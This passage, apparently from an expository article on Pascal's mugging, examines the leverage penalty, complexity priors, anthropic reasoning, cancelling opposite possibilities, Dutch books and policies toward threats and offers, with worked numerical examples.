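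10¹¹ × 10 ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

An agent needs only about 226 bits of evidence to overcome odds of 10⁶⁸ to 1 against, because 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸. Its eyes send its brain roughly a million bits a second. Most of those bits are irrelevant, but perhaps only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life would include the experience of looking around an ordinary room on Earth. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 10⁶⁹, which is more than the 10⁶⁸ needed.

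The agent may also suspect that it is in a simulation. If each human experience recurs in 10²⁰ simulations of the past, the agent's expected influence falls by a factor of 10²⁰. That would still leave 10⁴⁹ centuries, because 10⁸⁰ centuries shared equally among 10¹¹ people come to 10⁶⁹ each. The agent also doesn't need much more evidence to believe that it is important even by human standards. Being human already had a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸, and being one of 10,000 people whose work saves the galaxies is only 10 million times less likely than that.

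The penalty therefore requires only that the agent's experiences be at least as rare, among everyone who exists, as its supposed influence is. A person on Earth can meet that requirement for 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, but nobody can meet it for 3↑↑↑3 lives, because a lifetime of evidence cannot shift the odds enough. A century of sensation at a million bits a second comes to about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. If each bit has at least a one in a trillion chance of being an error, it can multiply the odds by at most a trillion, and all of them together by at most 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁶. Yudkowsky allowed a far larger factor, 10 to the power of 10²⁶, but even that is negligible beside a googolplex, let alone 3↑↑↑3. In a world with 3↑↑↑3 people, far more of them would hallucinate such an offer than receive a real one.

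The agent may still pay. That morning, it would have given less than a one in a billion chance to seeing the sky open. If an honest Matrix Lord would certainly have opened it, the sight multiplies the agent's credence in his offer by at least a billion:

expected lives saved = (10⁹ ÷ 3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 10⁹

So the agent gives the man five dollars, even though it is almost certain he is lying. It would have valued the offer exactly as much if he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives. Further displays of power would soon stop making his promise more credible, since a dishonest Matrix Lord can rearrange the planets as easily as an honest one.

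This improves on the original Muggle because the agent now changes what it does in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky still found the reasoning suspiciously clever. In the agent's place, he would have concluded that his prior had been a mistake, but an agent that never makes mistakes in reasoning can't draw that conclusion.

### Why simplicity has to count as well

Before the sky opens, the leverage penalty does not even stop the agent from paying the five dollars. If the agent's credence is exactly 1 in 3↑↑↑3, paying saves one life on average, which is well worth five dollars. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the agent haggles the mugger down to a penny for one five-hundredth as many lives. The penalty makes this smaller promise 500 times more probable, so the agent still saves one life on average, but for a cent.

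The larger problem is that a credence of 1/*N* falls only in proportion to the promise, so the infinitely many possible promises again add up to an infinite expected value. Yudkowsky's remedy was to apply a complexity penalty as well. A world with a shortest program of *L* bits keeps its usual weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and a position of power over *N* people within it gets 1/*N* of that. The contribution of each world to the expected number of lives is then at most:

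2⁻ᴸ × (1/*N*) × *N* = 2⁻ᴸ

These weights add up to at most 1, so the total is finite. De Blanc's theorems don't apply to the combined prior because *N* can grow faster than every computable function, so the credences have no computable lower bound.

The extra penalty makes the shabby man's offer nearly worthless. If his story takes 332 bits to describe, the offer is worth about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lives, however many he promises. But the penalty also stops the agent from responding to the open sky, because evidence favoring the story by a billion to one raises the value only to 10⁻⁹¹ lives. The agent needs 332 bits of evidence to raise it to one expected life. The man could supply them by correctly calling 332 coin tosses, provided that the agent's chance of dreaming or falling for a trick was smaller than the chance of guessing them all. That much evidence is very hard to get, but the amount required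 doesn't grow with the number of lives he promises, so the combined prior doesn't make the agent a Muggle in the original sense.

Yudkowsky worried that the two penalties, which have different origins, might contradict each other. To show that they need not, he described a reality that would fit both, drawing on the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. In this reality, each world has a share of existence equal to 2⁻ᴸ, divided equally among its parts, so each part of a world with 3↑↑↑3 parts gets 1/(3↑↑↑3) of that world's share. He called what is divided "magical reality fluid" so that the name would not be mistaken for an explanation. A reader trained in physics complained that nobody could test whether such a multiverse exists, but Yudkowsky needed it only to be consistent and did not claim that we live in it.

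This picture does not cover infinite worlds. Infinitely many parts cannot each receive an equal positive share, and "one person in *N*" has no clear meaning when there are infinitely many people. Yudkowsky suggested that infinity itself might be the problem. But an agent that follows Regularity has some credence in infinite worlds, so it needs a rule for them.

Another reader noticed that dividing a world's weight among its parts is much like dividing a program's weight among the steps it executes. Suppose *n* of a program's *t* steps belong to observers with the agent's exact evidence. The agent's credence in that world is then proportional to 2⁻ᴸ × *n*/*t*, which favours worlds packed with such observers. If one step in 10⁴⁰ belongs to them in one program, and one step in 1,000 does in an equally short program, the agent should favour the second by 10³⁷ to 1. Our universe appears to be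 mostly empty space, so the agent would have strong reason to think that it was really a simulated mind in a dense computer full of them. In 2007 Yudkowsky had doubted a penalty on computing time for much the same reason.

### Who belongs in the count

Suppose bystanders overhear the mugger. He has not made them an offer, so they have no leverage. If the penalty applies only to people with leverage, the bystanders may believe him but the agent may not, even though they all have the same evidence. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* imagined a few bystanders trying to interfere and others holding them back, because anyone who joined in would cut the chance of success by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

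The obvious answer is to attach the penalty to the agent's location. Hardly any of the 3↑↑↑3 people are near the agent, so the bystanders should be as doubtful as the agent. Another reader's lottery example supports this. In a smaller version, a planet of 10¹⁸ people holds a lottery with one winner, and pranksters dressed as lottery officials visit one person in a billion, so there are a billion false officials and one real one. A woman who finds an official at her door should think there is about a one in a billion chance that he is real. Neighbours who see him should think the same, even though only she could win the prize.

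A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post raised a harder case, in which the mugger adds that he will make sure all his victims know they are victims. The agent has no such knowledge, so if the story is true, the agent must be the decider. The agent may then seem to have no reason to divide by *N*.

Whether the penalty survives depends on how the agent reasons about its own place in the world. It survives if the agent treats itself as a random draw from everyone who exists. The chance that a random person turns out to be this agent is then about 1 in eight billion if the story is false and about 1 in *N* if it is true. Finding itself in the alley is therefore overwhelming evidence against the story, even though the agent would certainly be the decider if the story were true.

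But Solomonoff induction, as usually defined, involves no such draw. A program can pick out "the person the mugger is talking to" in a few bits, however many victims there are. As another commenter pointed out, keeping the penalty would mean changing the method so that it endorsed the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If there will be 200 billion, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half. If there will be 200 trillion, it is one in 2,000. Being among the first 100 billion would then favour the shorter future by 1,000 to 1, before we considered any evidence about wars or asteroids. Many people find this hard to accept, and the leverage penalty relies on the same kind of random draw.

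Some philosophers think an agent should favour worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain, because its own existence is more likely in a crowded world. This rule removes the penalty entirely. It multiplies the credence in the mugger's world by about *N*, and the chance of being the decider then divides it by *N*, which leaves the agent with the credence it had before Hanson's penalty. The rule also cancels the Doomsday Argument, which is one of its main attractions.

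### One victim instead of many

A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* tried to construct a world in which enormous influence is common. In this world, a Matrix Lord runs a googolplex or more simulations of human history, one after another. In each, he offers a few carefully selected people the same deal. For five dollars, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so counting the people who get it seems to allow a prior as high as one in a billion.

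The example involves enormous harm to individuals, which is easy to miss. If every refusal sends a speck into each of the next googolplex simulations, the later simulations each receive about a googolplex specks, spread over a few billion people. In general, people's average power over harm cannot exceed the average harm they suffer, unless several people control the same harm. Great power can therefore be common only if a single person can suffer an enormous amount. Yudkowsky left this out because he counted every fate as one unit.

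If one person could live long enough, the mugger would need only one victim. Another reader imagined a madman who claims to have a drug that gives immortality, a spaceship that repairs itself, and proof that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. He threatens to tie you up uncomfortably in the ship and launch it unless you give him five dollars. There is one decider and one victim, so counting people gives no reason to think this improbable. The same is true of Bostrom's mugger, because he promises all the happy days to Pascal himself.

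Yudkowsky answered by counting *causal nodes*, the individual events in a network of causes and effects. A life of 3↑↑↑3 years contains at least 3↑↑↑3 moments of thought and feeling, and each needs at least one node. By the earlier argument, at most about 100 nodes in every 3↑↑↑3 can be in a unique position to determine that many others. The agent's present moment would have to be one of them. For Bostrom's Pascal, the same count gives a prior of about 10⁻¹⁸ for controlling 10¹⁸ happy days. The expected reward is then about one day, and less once Pascal considers how unlikely Operators of the Seventh Dimension are.

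This reply works only if the agent should treat its present moment as a random draw from all the moments of its life. That is doubtful, since people remember the past and not the future, and someone in the alley already knows that they have not spent a trillion years in a spaceship. Another reply is that a ship lasting 3↑↑↑3 years must have about a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of failing each year, and no test could establish such reliability. But a short program can describe a world in which nothing ever breaks, so a complexity prior gives that world a non-negligible weight.

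Counting nodes also fails if the harm is intense instead of long. An agent's utility function might count one second of some special agony as 3↑↑↑3 utils. That second would contain few nodes, so the penalty would be small while the stakes would still be enormous. Human pain may have a maximum, but the definition of an ideal Bayesian agent doesn't require its utility function to be bounded.

The victims need not be people, either. In 2007 a commenter suggested that the mugger threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Pigs have experiences, so an agent could perhaps include them in the draw. But suppose the agent values only paperclips, and the mugger offers it 3↑↑↑↑3 of them. A paperclip has no point of view, so the agent could never have found itself to be one. Counting causal nodes restores the penalty, since events happen in wire as they do in a brain. This works only if the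 agent treats itself as a random draw from all events, including those in wire, but an agent that is wondering which event it is already knows that it is not in a paperclip.

### Is the penalty a patch?

The first comment under *Pascal's Muggle* called the leverage penalty a "kludge", a clumsy repair that keeps two theories when at least one of them must be wrong. Another reader objected that an agent's probabilities should reflect the world as closely as possible, and that problems with its utilities are no reason to alter those probabilities. If either had to change, this reader preferred to change the utilities, since they are meant to represent what the agent wants.

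The charge is partly fair. Yudkowsky did argue that his expected utilities could converge only if his credence in the offer was around 1 in 3↑↑↑3 or less, which infers what the agent should believe from what decision theory needs. But Hanson's original point was that few people can each control the fates of many, just as few people can win a lottery, and this does not depend on expected utility. The word "patch" better fits the later extensions, such as counting the events inside a paperclip, which were proposed only because counting people was not enough.

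Hanson wrote in 2013 that the penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to propose more scenarios that challenge it. Yudkowsky first called the problem "semi-open", but changed this to "wide open" after a reader replied that even a correct solution would need strong arguments behind it before anyone could safely build it into an AI.

A further difficulty is that the penalty protects the agent only if it gives practically no weight to any rule without the penalty. One reader remarked that a lifetime of evidence could never justify a probability as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Hanson's defenders can reply that the figure comes from counting, not from evidence, but the count depends on a disputed rule about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose the agent puts a millionth of its prior weight on the rule that favours crowded worlds and the rest on the rule that keeps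 the penalty. Under the rule that favours crowded worlds, the credence in the mugger's offer does not shrink as *N* grows. Even a millionth of that credence is far more than 1 in 3↑↑↑3, so the agent pays.

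## Do opposite possibilities cancel the claim?

Bostrom's Pascal works out what he might gain by handing over his wallet but never asks what he might gain by keeping it. Expected utility depends on both. If the promised reward is worth *V* and the wallet is worth *c*, the expected gain from paying is:

(P(reward if he pays) − P(reward if he refuses)) × *V* − *c*

Pascal calculated his figure of 99 utils by treating the chance of a reward for refusing as zero. Suppose instead that some unseen being is exactly as likely to give him 10¹⁸ happy days for keeping his wallet. The difference in the brackets is then zero, and he simply loses one happy day by paying. A larger promise changes nothing as long as the two probabilities stay equal, so this reply, unlike the leverage penalty, works even if the agent's credence doesn't shrink as the promise grows.

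### Many muggers

In Hiller and Hasan's version of the mugging, a Stranger interrupts as Pascal reaches for his wallet and asks how anyone can be sure that the Boss and her associates are on the mugger's side. Suppose Pascal declines the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, the mugger leaves, and one of the associates then gives Pascal just as many days of bliss because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he can't give it zero credence, because his own offer relies on Pascal's reluctance to give any possible event zero credence. He can only object that he is there in person and has given his word, while the associate's gift is idle speculation.

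Hiller and Hasan think the mugging works by controlling what Pascal includes in his calculation. They call a possibility *decision-theoretically salient* if the agent has considered it, either individually or as part of a series covered by one formula. The mugger mentions remote rewards for paying, which makes them salient, but doesn't mention equally remote rewards for refusing, so Pascal counts only the rewards for paying.

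Pascal first tries to explain why the unlikely outcomes of paying and refusing should balance by giving every story that breaks the laws of nature the same tiny probability. This fails because some of these stories combine several others, and a combination is normally less probable than its parts. The Stranger instead suggests pairing each unlikely outcome of paying with an unlikely outcome of refusing that has the same probability and the same reward. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, but it is just as likely to grow wings and land in Pascal's own sink if he keeps it.

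An agent may therefore ignore a newly salient reward if it finds a matching opposite possibility that it had overlooked. If a series of rewards becomes salient, the agent needs to pair each one with its own matching opposite. A small probability alone doesn't justify ignoring a possibility. A car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so Pascal should count the risk however slight it is.

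The mugger tries to get around this by dividing a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out in 10 seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these possibilities is extremely improbable, but moving away would make each even less probable. No opposite possibility cancels any of them, so Pascal should count them all, and he steps back.

Salience explains how a human can miscalculate, but an ideal agent's prior already covers both sides. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends on whether its credences match. The Stranger admits that if the two sides had different totals, Pascal should perhaps accept the offer, but he sees no reason to think they do.

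If the match were exact, even an agent whose unbounded utilities gave both acts an infinite expected value would have a reason to keep the wallet. Both acts would offer the same chance of every remote reward, and keeping the wallet would add one happy day whichever reward the agent received.

### How exact is exact?

Suppose Pascal has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that refusing will bring him 10⁴⁰ happy days, and his credence that paying will do so is higher by 10⁻³⁰. The larger credence is only 1.00000000000001 times the smaller. Yet the expected gain from paying is:

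10⁻³⁰ × 10⁴⁰ − 1 ≈ 10¹⁰ utils

That is ten billion happy days, or about 27 million years. Pascal can keep his wallet only if the probability of the reward is at most 10⁻⁴⁰ higher when he pays than when he refuses. Each zero the mugger adds to his promise requires those two probabilities to match to one more decimal place.

If refusing were more likely than handing over the wallet to bring the reward, even by a probability of only 10⁻³⁰, Pascal would keep his wallet, but his preferences would still be unreasonable. He would sacrifice almost ten billion happy days to avoid handing over a wallet worth one happy day.

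Readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued almost at once about whether opposite possibilities cancel. Tom McCabe pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all he knew, cause immense suffering in a world that runs ours as a simulation. He saw no reason to stop typing it, since it was just as likely to save lives there. Another reader agreed, arguing that the reversed hypothesis is equally complex and has the same evidence for it. Yudkowsky accepted that infinite rewards might cancel, since infinities are "all the same size", but he doubted that finite ones would. He argued that an AI that actually computed its credences would have no motive to make them equal, and that with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a difference of 1/2^googolplex between them would determine its choice.

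Under a complexity prior, the difference could easily be much larger than that, because the program in which the Operator rewards refusal need only be one bit longer than the one in which he rewards payment.

Even if the opposite possibilities cancelled exactly at first, what the man says would unbalance them. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky supposes that the agent begins with equal credence that paying the man will save 3↑↑↑3 people and that it will kill them, equal to as many decimal places as the stakes require. The man then says that he will save them. Someone who intended to kill them might well say the same, but not with exactly the same probability.

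### Would an Operator reward refusal?

Hiller and Hasan reply that asking for the wallet makes the man less likely to be an Operator. That may be true, but it does not answer Yudkowsky. Let *q* be Pascal's credence, after hearing the offer, that the man is an Operator. Let *a* be the chance that an Operator who made this offer would reward payment, and *b* the chance that he would reward refusal. Leaving other beings aside, the difference that matters is:

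*q* × (*a* − *b*)

Doubts about the man's powers make *q* smaller, but only *a* and *b* determine whether the difference is positive, negative or zero.

For Bostrom's Pascal, *a* is 10 per cent (10⁻¹⁶ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵). He should refuse an offer of 10¹⁸ days only if *b* is at least 9.9 per cent, and an offer of 10²¹ days only if *b* is at least 9.9999 per cent.

It is hard to see why *b* would be so close to *a*. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another objected that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so what we know about people may not apply to him. The reply was that he would still be a thinking being, and that the link between such beings' words and actions is probably weaker than it is for humans but still above zero. Most beings who propose a trade presumably want the other side to accept it, though an Operator might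 be testing Pascal and plan to reward him for refusing.

The forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* counters the mugger with an "anti-mugger" who will give Pascal 100 quadrillion utils if he refuses. One reader replied that, according to some philosophers, testimony is a basic source of evidence, so a person's saying something is always at least a slight reason to believe it. An agent that thinks these philosophers might be right should slightly favour the mugger it has met over an anti-mugger it has made up. The original poster answered that he could make the anti-mugger's payoff large enough to offset this.

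Another reader objected that this would rule out almost any decision. Someone about to give to an animal charity could imagine a demon who will torture everyone on Earth forever if they do, with the torture as bad as it needs to be to outweigh the good the gift would do. An ideal agent could not use this trick to avoid paying, because it already had some credence in both the anti-mugger and the demon, with payoffs of every size, and inventing a story gives it little or no evidence that the story is true.

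### A pint for the future of humanity

Balfour describes a mugging that involves no magic. In a pub, a stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and could stop the plague if it had another £2 for its electricity bill. No other pub stocks the beer. Pascal only has to buy the stranger a pint.

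Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If it is real, he gives a one in a million chance to the pint making the difference. The Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives in all, so the pint saves:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out from some other cause before the billion years are over. That still leaves an expected tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 (Balfour's mugger says 200), so Pascal buys the pint.

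The cancellation reply is easier to defend here, because the stakes depend on how long the Earth stays habitable and the mugger cannot raise them by promising more. The £2 might instead keep open a laboratory that leaks a plague. If the chance that the pint dooms humanity were within one part in 2,000 of the chance that it saves humanity, the expected gain or loss from buying it would be no more than about a day of life. But nothing Pascal knows about breweries or vaccines suggests that the two chances are that close.

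As Pascal leaves, the mugger warns him that "the future of humanity itself" will mug him from now on, because every choice he makes slightly affects the risk of extinction. Driving to one of two grocery shops, for example, makes him slightly more likely to pass an important diplomatic building and crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely. Pascal replies that shopping there could also do good. The shop has calming blue packaging, while its rival's is a fierce orange. His custom helps keep the shop in business, and its packaging might one day soothe a politician who would otherwise have made a rash decision. Since he can't work out either risk, he proposes to treat them as equal. The mugger answers that being able to tell a story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally probable, and that even the slightest difference is enough to determine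 where Pascal should shop.

Hiller and Hasan say that their solution answers Balfour only where the tiny risks are symmetrical. They reject his conclusion because they believe that at least some of these risks are, but they do not argue for that belief in detail. The risks in the case of the two shops do not seem symmetrical. Like the emissions from Pascal's car, a crash with an envoy has ordinary causes, and Pascal has some evidence about them.

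### Symmetry and ignorance

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes cases in which an agent has good reason for equal credences from cases in which it simply can't tell. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when you both reach other places, which affects whom other people meet and which children they conceive, and those children's actions have further effects. We have no reason to expect the actual effects to cancel. If a million independent effects are the same size and each is equally likely to be good or bad, the total good and total bad will typically differ by hundreds of times the size of one effect.

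The *expected* effects can still cancel. Helping an elderly woman across the road could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but leaving her on the pavement could just as plausibly do so. Greaves thinks you should give these two possibilities equal credence.

The argument that opposite possibilities cancel relies on some version of the Principle of Indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" makes the probability of red 1/2, but dividing them into ten colours makes it 1/10. Still, someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed should give heads a probability of 1/2. Greaves concludes that the principle needs limits, though she admits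 that nobody has yet worked out exactly what they are.

No version of the principle covers Greaves's other kind of case. Charities that hand out bednets save children from malaria, which also affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be better and that it would be worse, with no obvious way to weigh them. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetric. Greaves denies that an agent must give equal credence to a claim and its negation whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

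Pascal makes this mistake with the shops. Traffic near diplomatic buildings and the effect of colour on mood are unrelated, so he has no reason to expect the risks to be equal.

One way to check for symmetry is to swap the two acts everywhere in the agent's evidence and see whether anything relevant changes. In the case of the old lady, the swap seems to change nothing that bears on the distant future. In the mugger's case, swapping "pay" and "refuse" would turn his promise into a promise to reward refusal, which he never made. So the agent's evidence is not symmetrical after he speaks, even if it was before.

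In ordinary life, it is often enough for opposite possibilities to cancel roughly. If moving your hand changes the chance of a hurricane by one in a trillion, and the hurricane would eliminate ten million happy days, the expected effect is a hundred-thousandth of a day. But a mugger who can name any number can make the stakes large enough for even such a small difference in probability to matter.

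Greaves also considers letting an agent that cannot weigh its reasons have a set of credence functions instead of one. Some functions in the set might make the probability of gaining 10⁴⁰ days higher by 10⁻³⁰ if Pascal pays, and others might make it higher by the same amount if he refuses. The expected gain from paying would then range from minus ten billion days to plus ten billion. On the most permissive rule she discusses, an act is allowed unless every function in the set ranks some alternative above it, so Pascal could pay or refuse. An ideal Bayesian agent has only one credence function, and unless that function makes the two probabilities almost exactly equal, the agent must choose whichever act is more likely to bring the 10⁴⁰ days.

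## What policy should the agent adopt before it meets a mugger?

An agent that pays one mugger has the same reason to pay the next. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* warned that anyone could then take ten dollars from it as many times as they wanted. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes the deal as "a money pump or a Dutch Book" that the mugger can offer until the agent is broke. If that is right, the agent fails by its own standards as well as ours.

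### Why paying is not a Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses whatever happens, like the two tickets that cost $105 and return $100. A money pump is a series of trades that the agent likes individually, but the last one leaves it with what it had at the start, minus some money. Muggings fit neither definition, because the agent comes out ahead if even one mugger keeps a large enough promise. Suppose Pascal pays one util each to a million muggers who each promise him 10¹⁸ happy days, and he gives each an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest. He will almost certainly lose a million utils, but he has about one chance in ten billion of gaining 10¹⁸ or more, and his expected gain is 99 million.

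Another commenter on the same post imagined an agent that pays $10 at a time for a one in a quadrillion chance of a reward. Even with all the money in the world, it would have a 94 per cent chance of going broke before it got the reward. It would also learn very little from the failed promises, because it expected nearly all of them to fail.

*Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* replaces the mugger with a casino whose honesty is not in doubt. The casino charges ten paperclips to roll a die with a googolplex sides, and makes 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips if the die lands on 1. An agent that wanted only paperclips would keep playing and almost certainly lose all it had. This is not a Dutch book, because the die can land on 1 and so the loss is not guaranteed.

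An agent with unbounded utility does face a real Dutch book if someone can offer it infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell an example by the philosopher Vann McGee. A man will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Here are the first four of his bets, in utils:

| Bet | Agent wins | Agent loses | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
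| 1 | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 if it is on toss 2 | 4 if it is on toss 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 21 if it is on toss 3 | 10 if it is on toss 2 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 45 if it is on toss 4 | 22 if it is on toss 3 | 0.0625 |

Every bet in the series has a positive expected gain, yet an agent that takes them all loses exactly 1 util. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent wins 21 utils on bet 3, loses 22 on bet 4, and neither wins nor loses anything on the other bets. An agent that stopped after bet 3 would have a 3/4 chance of losing 1 util and a 1/8 chance of winning 21. A series of muggings is like those first three bets, but with much longer odds.

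Arntzenius and colleagues deny that even the infinite series shows the agent to be irrational. They compare it to an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever she does about the others. If she can decide about all the pieces at once, she should choose some large finite number. But if she has to decide piece by piece, and no choice influences the later ones, then it is rational to take each piece, and she ends up having to leave the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute such losses to an "inability to self bind", not to irrationality.

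If Pascal could bind himself to a policy in advance, he would bind himself to pay. Unlike Eve, who wants to stop at some point, he expects to gain from every mugger, however many he plans for. He has reason to choose another policy only if it would change what muggers do, or if he doubts his own future judgement.

### Threats and offers

Yudkowsky's original mugger made a threat, while Bostrom's made an offer. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that the threat version disappears if the agent commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail. A mugger has little reason to threaten someone he knows will never pay.

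An ideal agent would need to make this commitment early. Once someone has made the threat, it is too late to deter him, and paying may again have the higher expected utility. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers a more drastic precaution. In its example, a machine wants as many paperclips as possible, and someone who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips unless the machine hands over a few resources. The machine could give in even if its credence in the threat were only 10⁻¹². It might therefore change its utility function beforehand, so that giving in would no longer maximise its utility. Binding itself to refuse, if it could, would be a smaller change, since it would still want the same things.

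A policy of refusing to pay is worth adopting only if it lowers the chance of the threatened deaths, and it may not. Suppose an agent with a reputation for paying has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being threatened by a real Matrix Lord, and one Matrix Lord in ten would take the money and kill his victims anyway. The chance of the deaths is then 10⁻²¹. Suppose also that a reputation for refusing makes these threats a thousand times rarer, but every Matrix Lord who still makes one carries it out. The chance is then 10⁻²³, so refusing is a hundred times safer. The mugger can't reverse this by threatening more people, because that raises the expected number of deaths by the same factor under both policies.

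If every Matrix Lord kept his word after receiving the money, a reputation for paying would prevent all the deaths. Refusing would then be better only if it deterred threats almost perfectly, because even a 10⁻²³ chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths is far worse than losing five dollars. Some Matrix Lords may not have heard of the agent's policy, and some may enjoy killing. A commitment to refuse therefore helps against threats but doesn't solve the problem.

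A policy of ignoring threats doesn't help against offers. If Pascal became famous for refusing offers, liars would leave him alone, but a real Operator might too. By his own figures, he would give up an expected 99 utils each time he refused. A mugger who learns that an agent ignores threats can also present himself as a rescuer. The Matrix Lord in *Pascal's Muggle* asks for five dollars to save lives, and the stranger in Balfour's pub wants a pint to stop a plague he didn't start.

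### What a reputation for paying does

A reputation for paying attracts liars, and each new liar makes the claim weaker evidence. Suppose Pascal expects there to be 10⁻¹⁶ real Operators among the world's eight billion people, and thinks that a real one would be certain to make him an offer this year. His credence in any one offer depends on how many other people make it:

| People who make the offer falsely | Likelihood ratio | Pascal's credence in each offer | Happy days that make the trade fair |
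|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 8 million | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| 1 million | 8,000 | 10⁻²² | 10²² |
| All 8 billion | 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, a liar is as likely to make the offer as an Operator, so the offer is no evidence that the mugger is an Operator. Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ days is then worth about a hundred-millionth of a day. But the liars can promise more than 8 × 10²⁵ days, and Pascal would then want to pay all eight billion of them.

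Pascal might do better to ask for proof. He could toss a coin 20 times and pay only someone who called every toss correctly, which a liar would do about once in a million attempts. A real Operator could presumably do it every time, but might take offence and leave. With Bostrom's figures, the expected reward is 100 utils, and the test saves Pascal nearly 1 util by turning liars away. He should therefore ask for it if the chance of giving offence is below about 1 per cent. The larger the promise, the lower that chance must be, so a large enough promise would make asking too risky. If the mugger promised 10²¹ days, for example, the chance would have to be below 0.001 per cent.

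### When the agent may misjudge its own probabilities

Setting aside a plan's effects on other people, an ideal agent reaches the same answer whether it plans in advance or decides on the spot. Russell's Pascal explains that when he meets a mugger, his new credences will be his present ones conditional on what he sees. So if paying a man with a pale face and dark eyes will look worthwhile tomorrow, planning to pay such a man looks worthwhile today.

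His friend Arnauld points out that this assumes Pascal will update correctly in a dark alley, while dealing with very small probabilities. Bostrom's offer is worth 100 utils at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ but only a tenth of a util at 10⁻¹⁹, so a small mistake could make a bad deal look good.

Pascal tries a simple model with two equally common types of mugger. Given how they look, the more credible type has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the less credible type has a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, and guesses at random. Arnauld calculates that, whatever Pascal guesses, the chance that the mugger is honest is the average:

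(½ × 10⁻¹⁶) + (½ × 10⁻²⁰) = 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷

Suppose the mugger always offers what Pascal will think is a 50 per cent profit. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are really worth about 0.75 utils. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are really worth about 7,500 utils. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the mugger who looks more honest and pay the one who looks less honest. This plan doesn't protect him from Bostrom's mugger, who offered a hundredfold return, because that offer is worth 50 utils even if Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶.

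Pascal replies that if he knows his guesses are random, he should ignore them and keep his credence at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. An ideal agent would do that. Arnauld answers that a real person's impressions carry some information, and that people can misjudge how far to trust them.

His own model allows for this by using *log odds*, the base-10 logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For tiny probabilities this is almost exactly the exponent, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Arnauld supposes that the correct log odds for the muggers Pascal might meet are normally distributed with mean −16 and standard deviation 2. Pascal's estimate, *y*, equals the correct log odds plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so he is as likely to overestimate a probability by a factor of ten as to underestimate it by that factor.

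After Pascal makes his estimate, Bayes' rule gives a new normal distribution for the correct log odds. Its variance, *v*, and mean, *m*, are:

*v* = 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/9) = 36/13 ≈ 2.77

*m* = *v* × (−16/4 + *y*/9) = (4*y* − 144)/13

Pascal's corrected credence is the average of the probabilities in this distribution. It is larger than 10ᵐ, because the highest probabilities contribute most to the average. In the same way, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is nearly four times the middle figure. For a normal distribution of log odds far below zero, the formula is:

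corrected credence = 10^(*m* + *v* × (ln 10)/2) ≈ 10^(*m* + 3.19)

Russell's printed figures don't agree with this formula:

| Pascal's estimate | Corrected credence | Change to the estimate | Change according to Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | divide by 9.2 | divide by about 5,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | multiply by 2.6 | divide by 225 |
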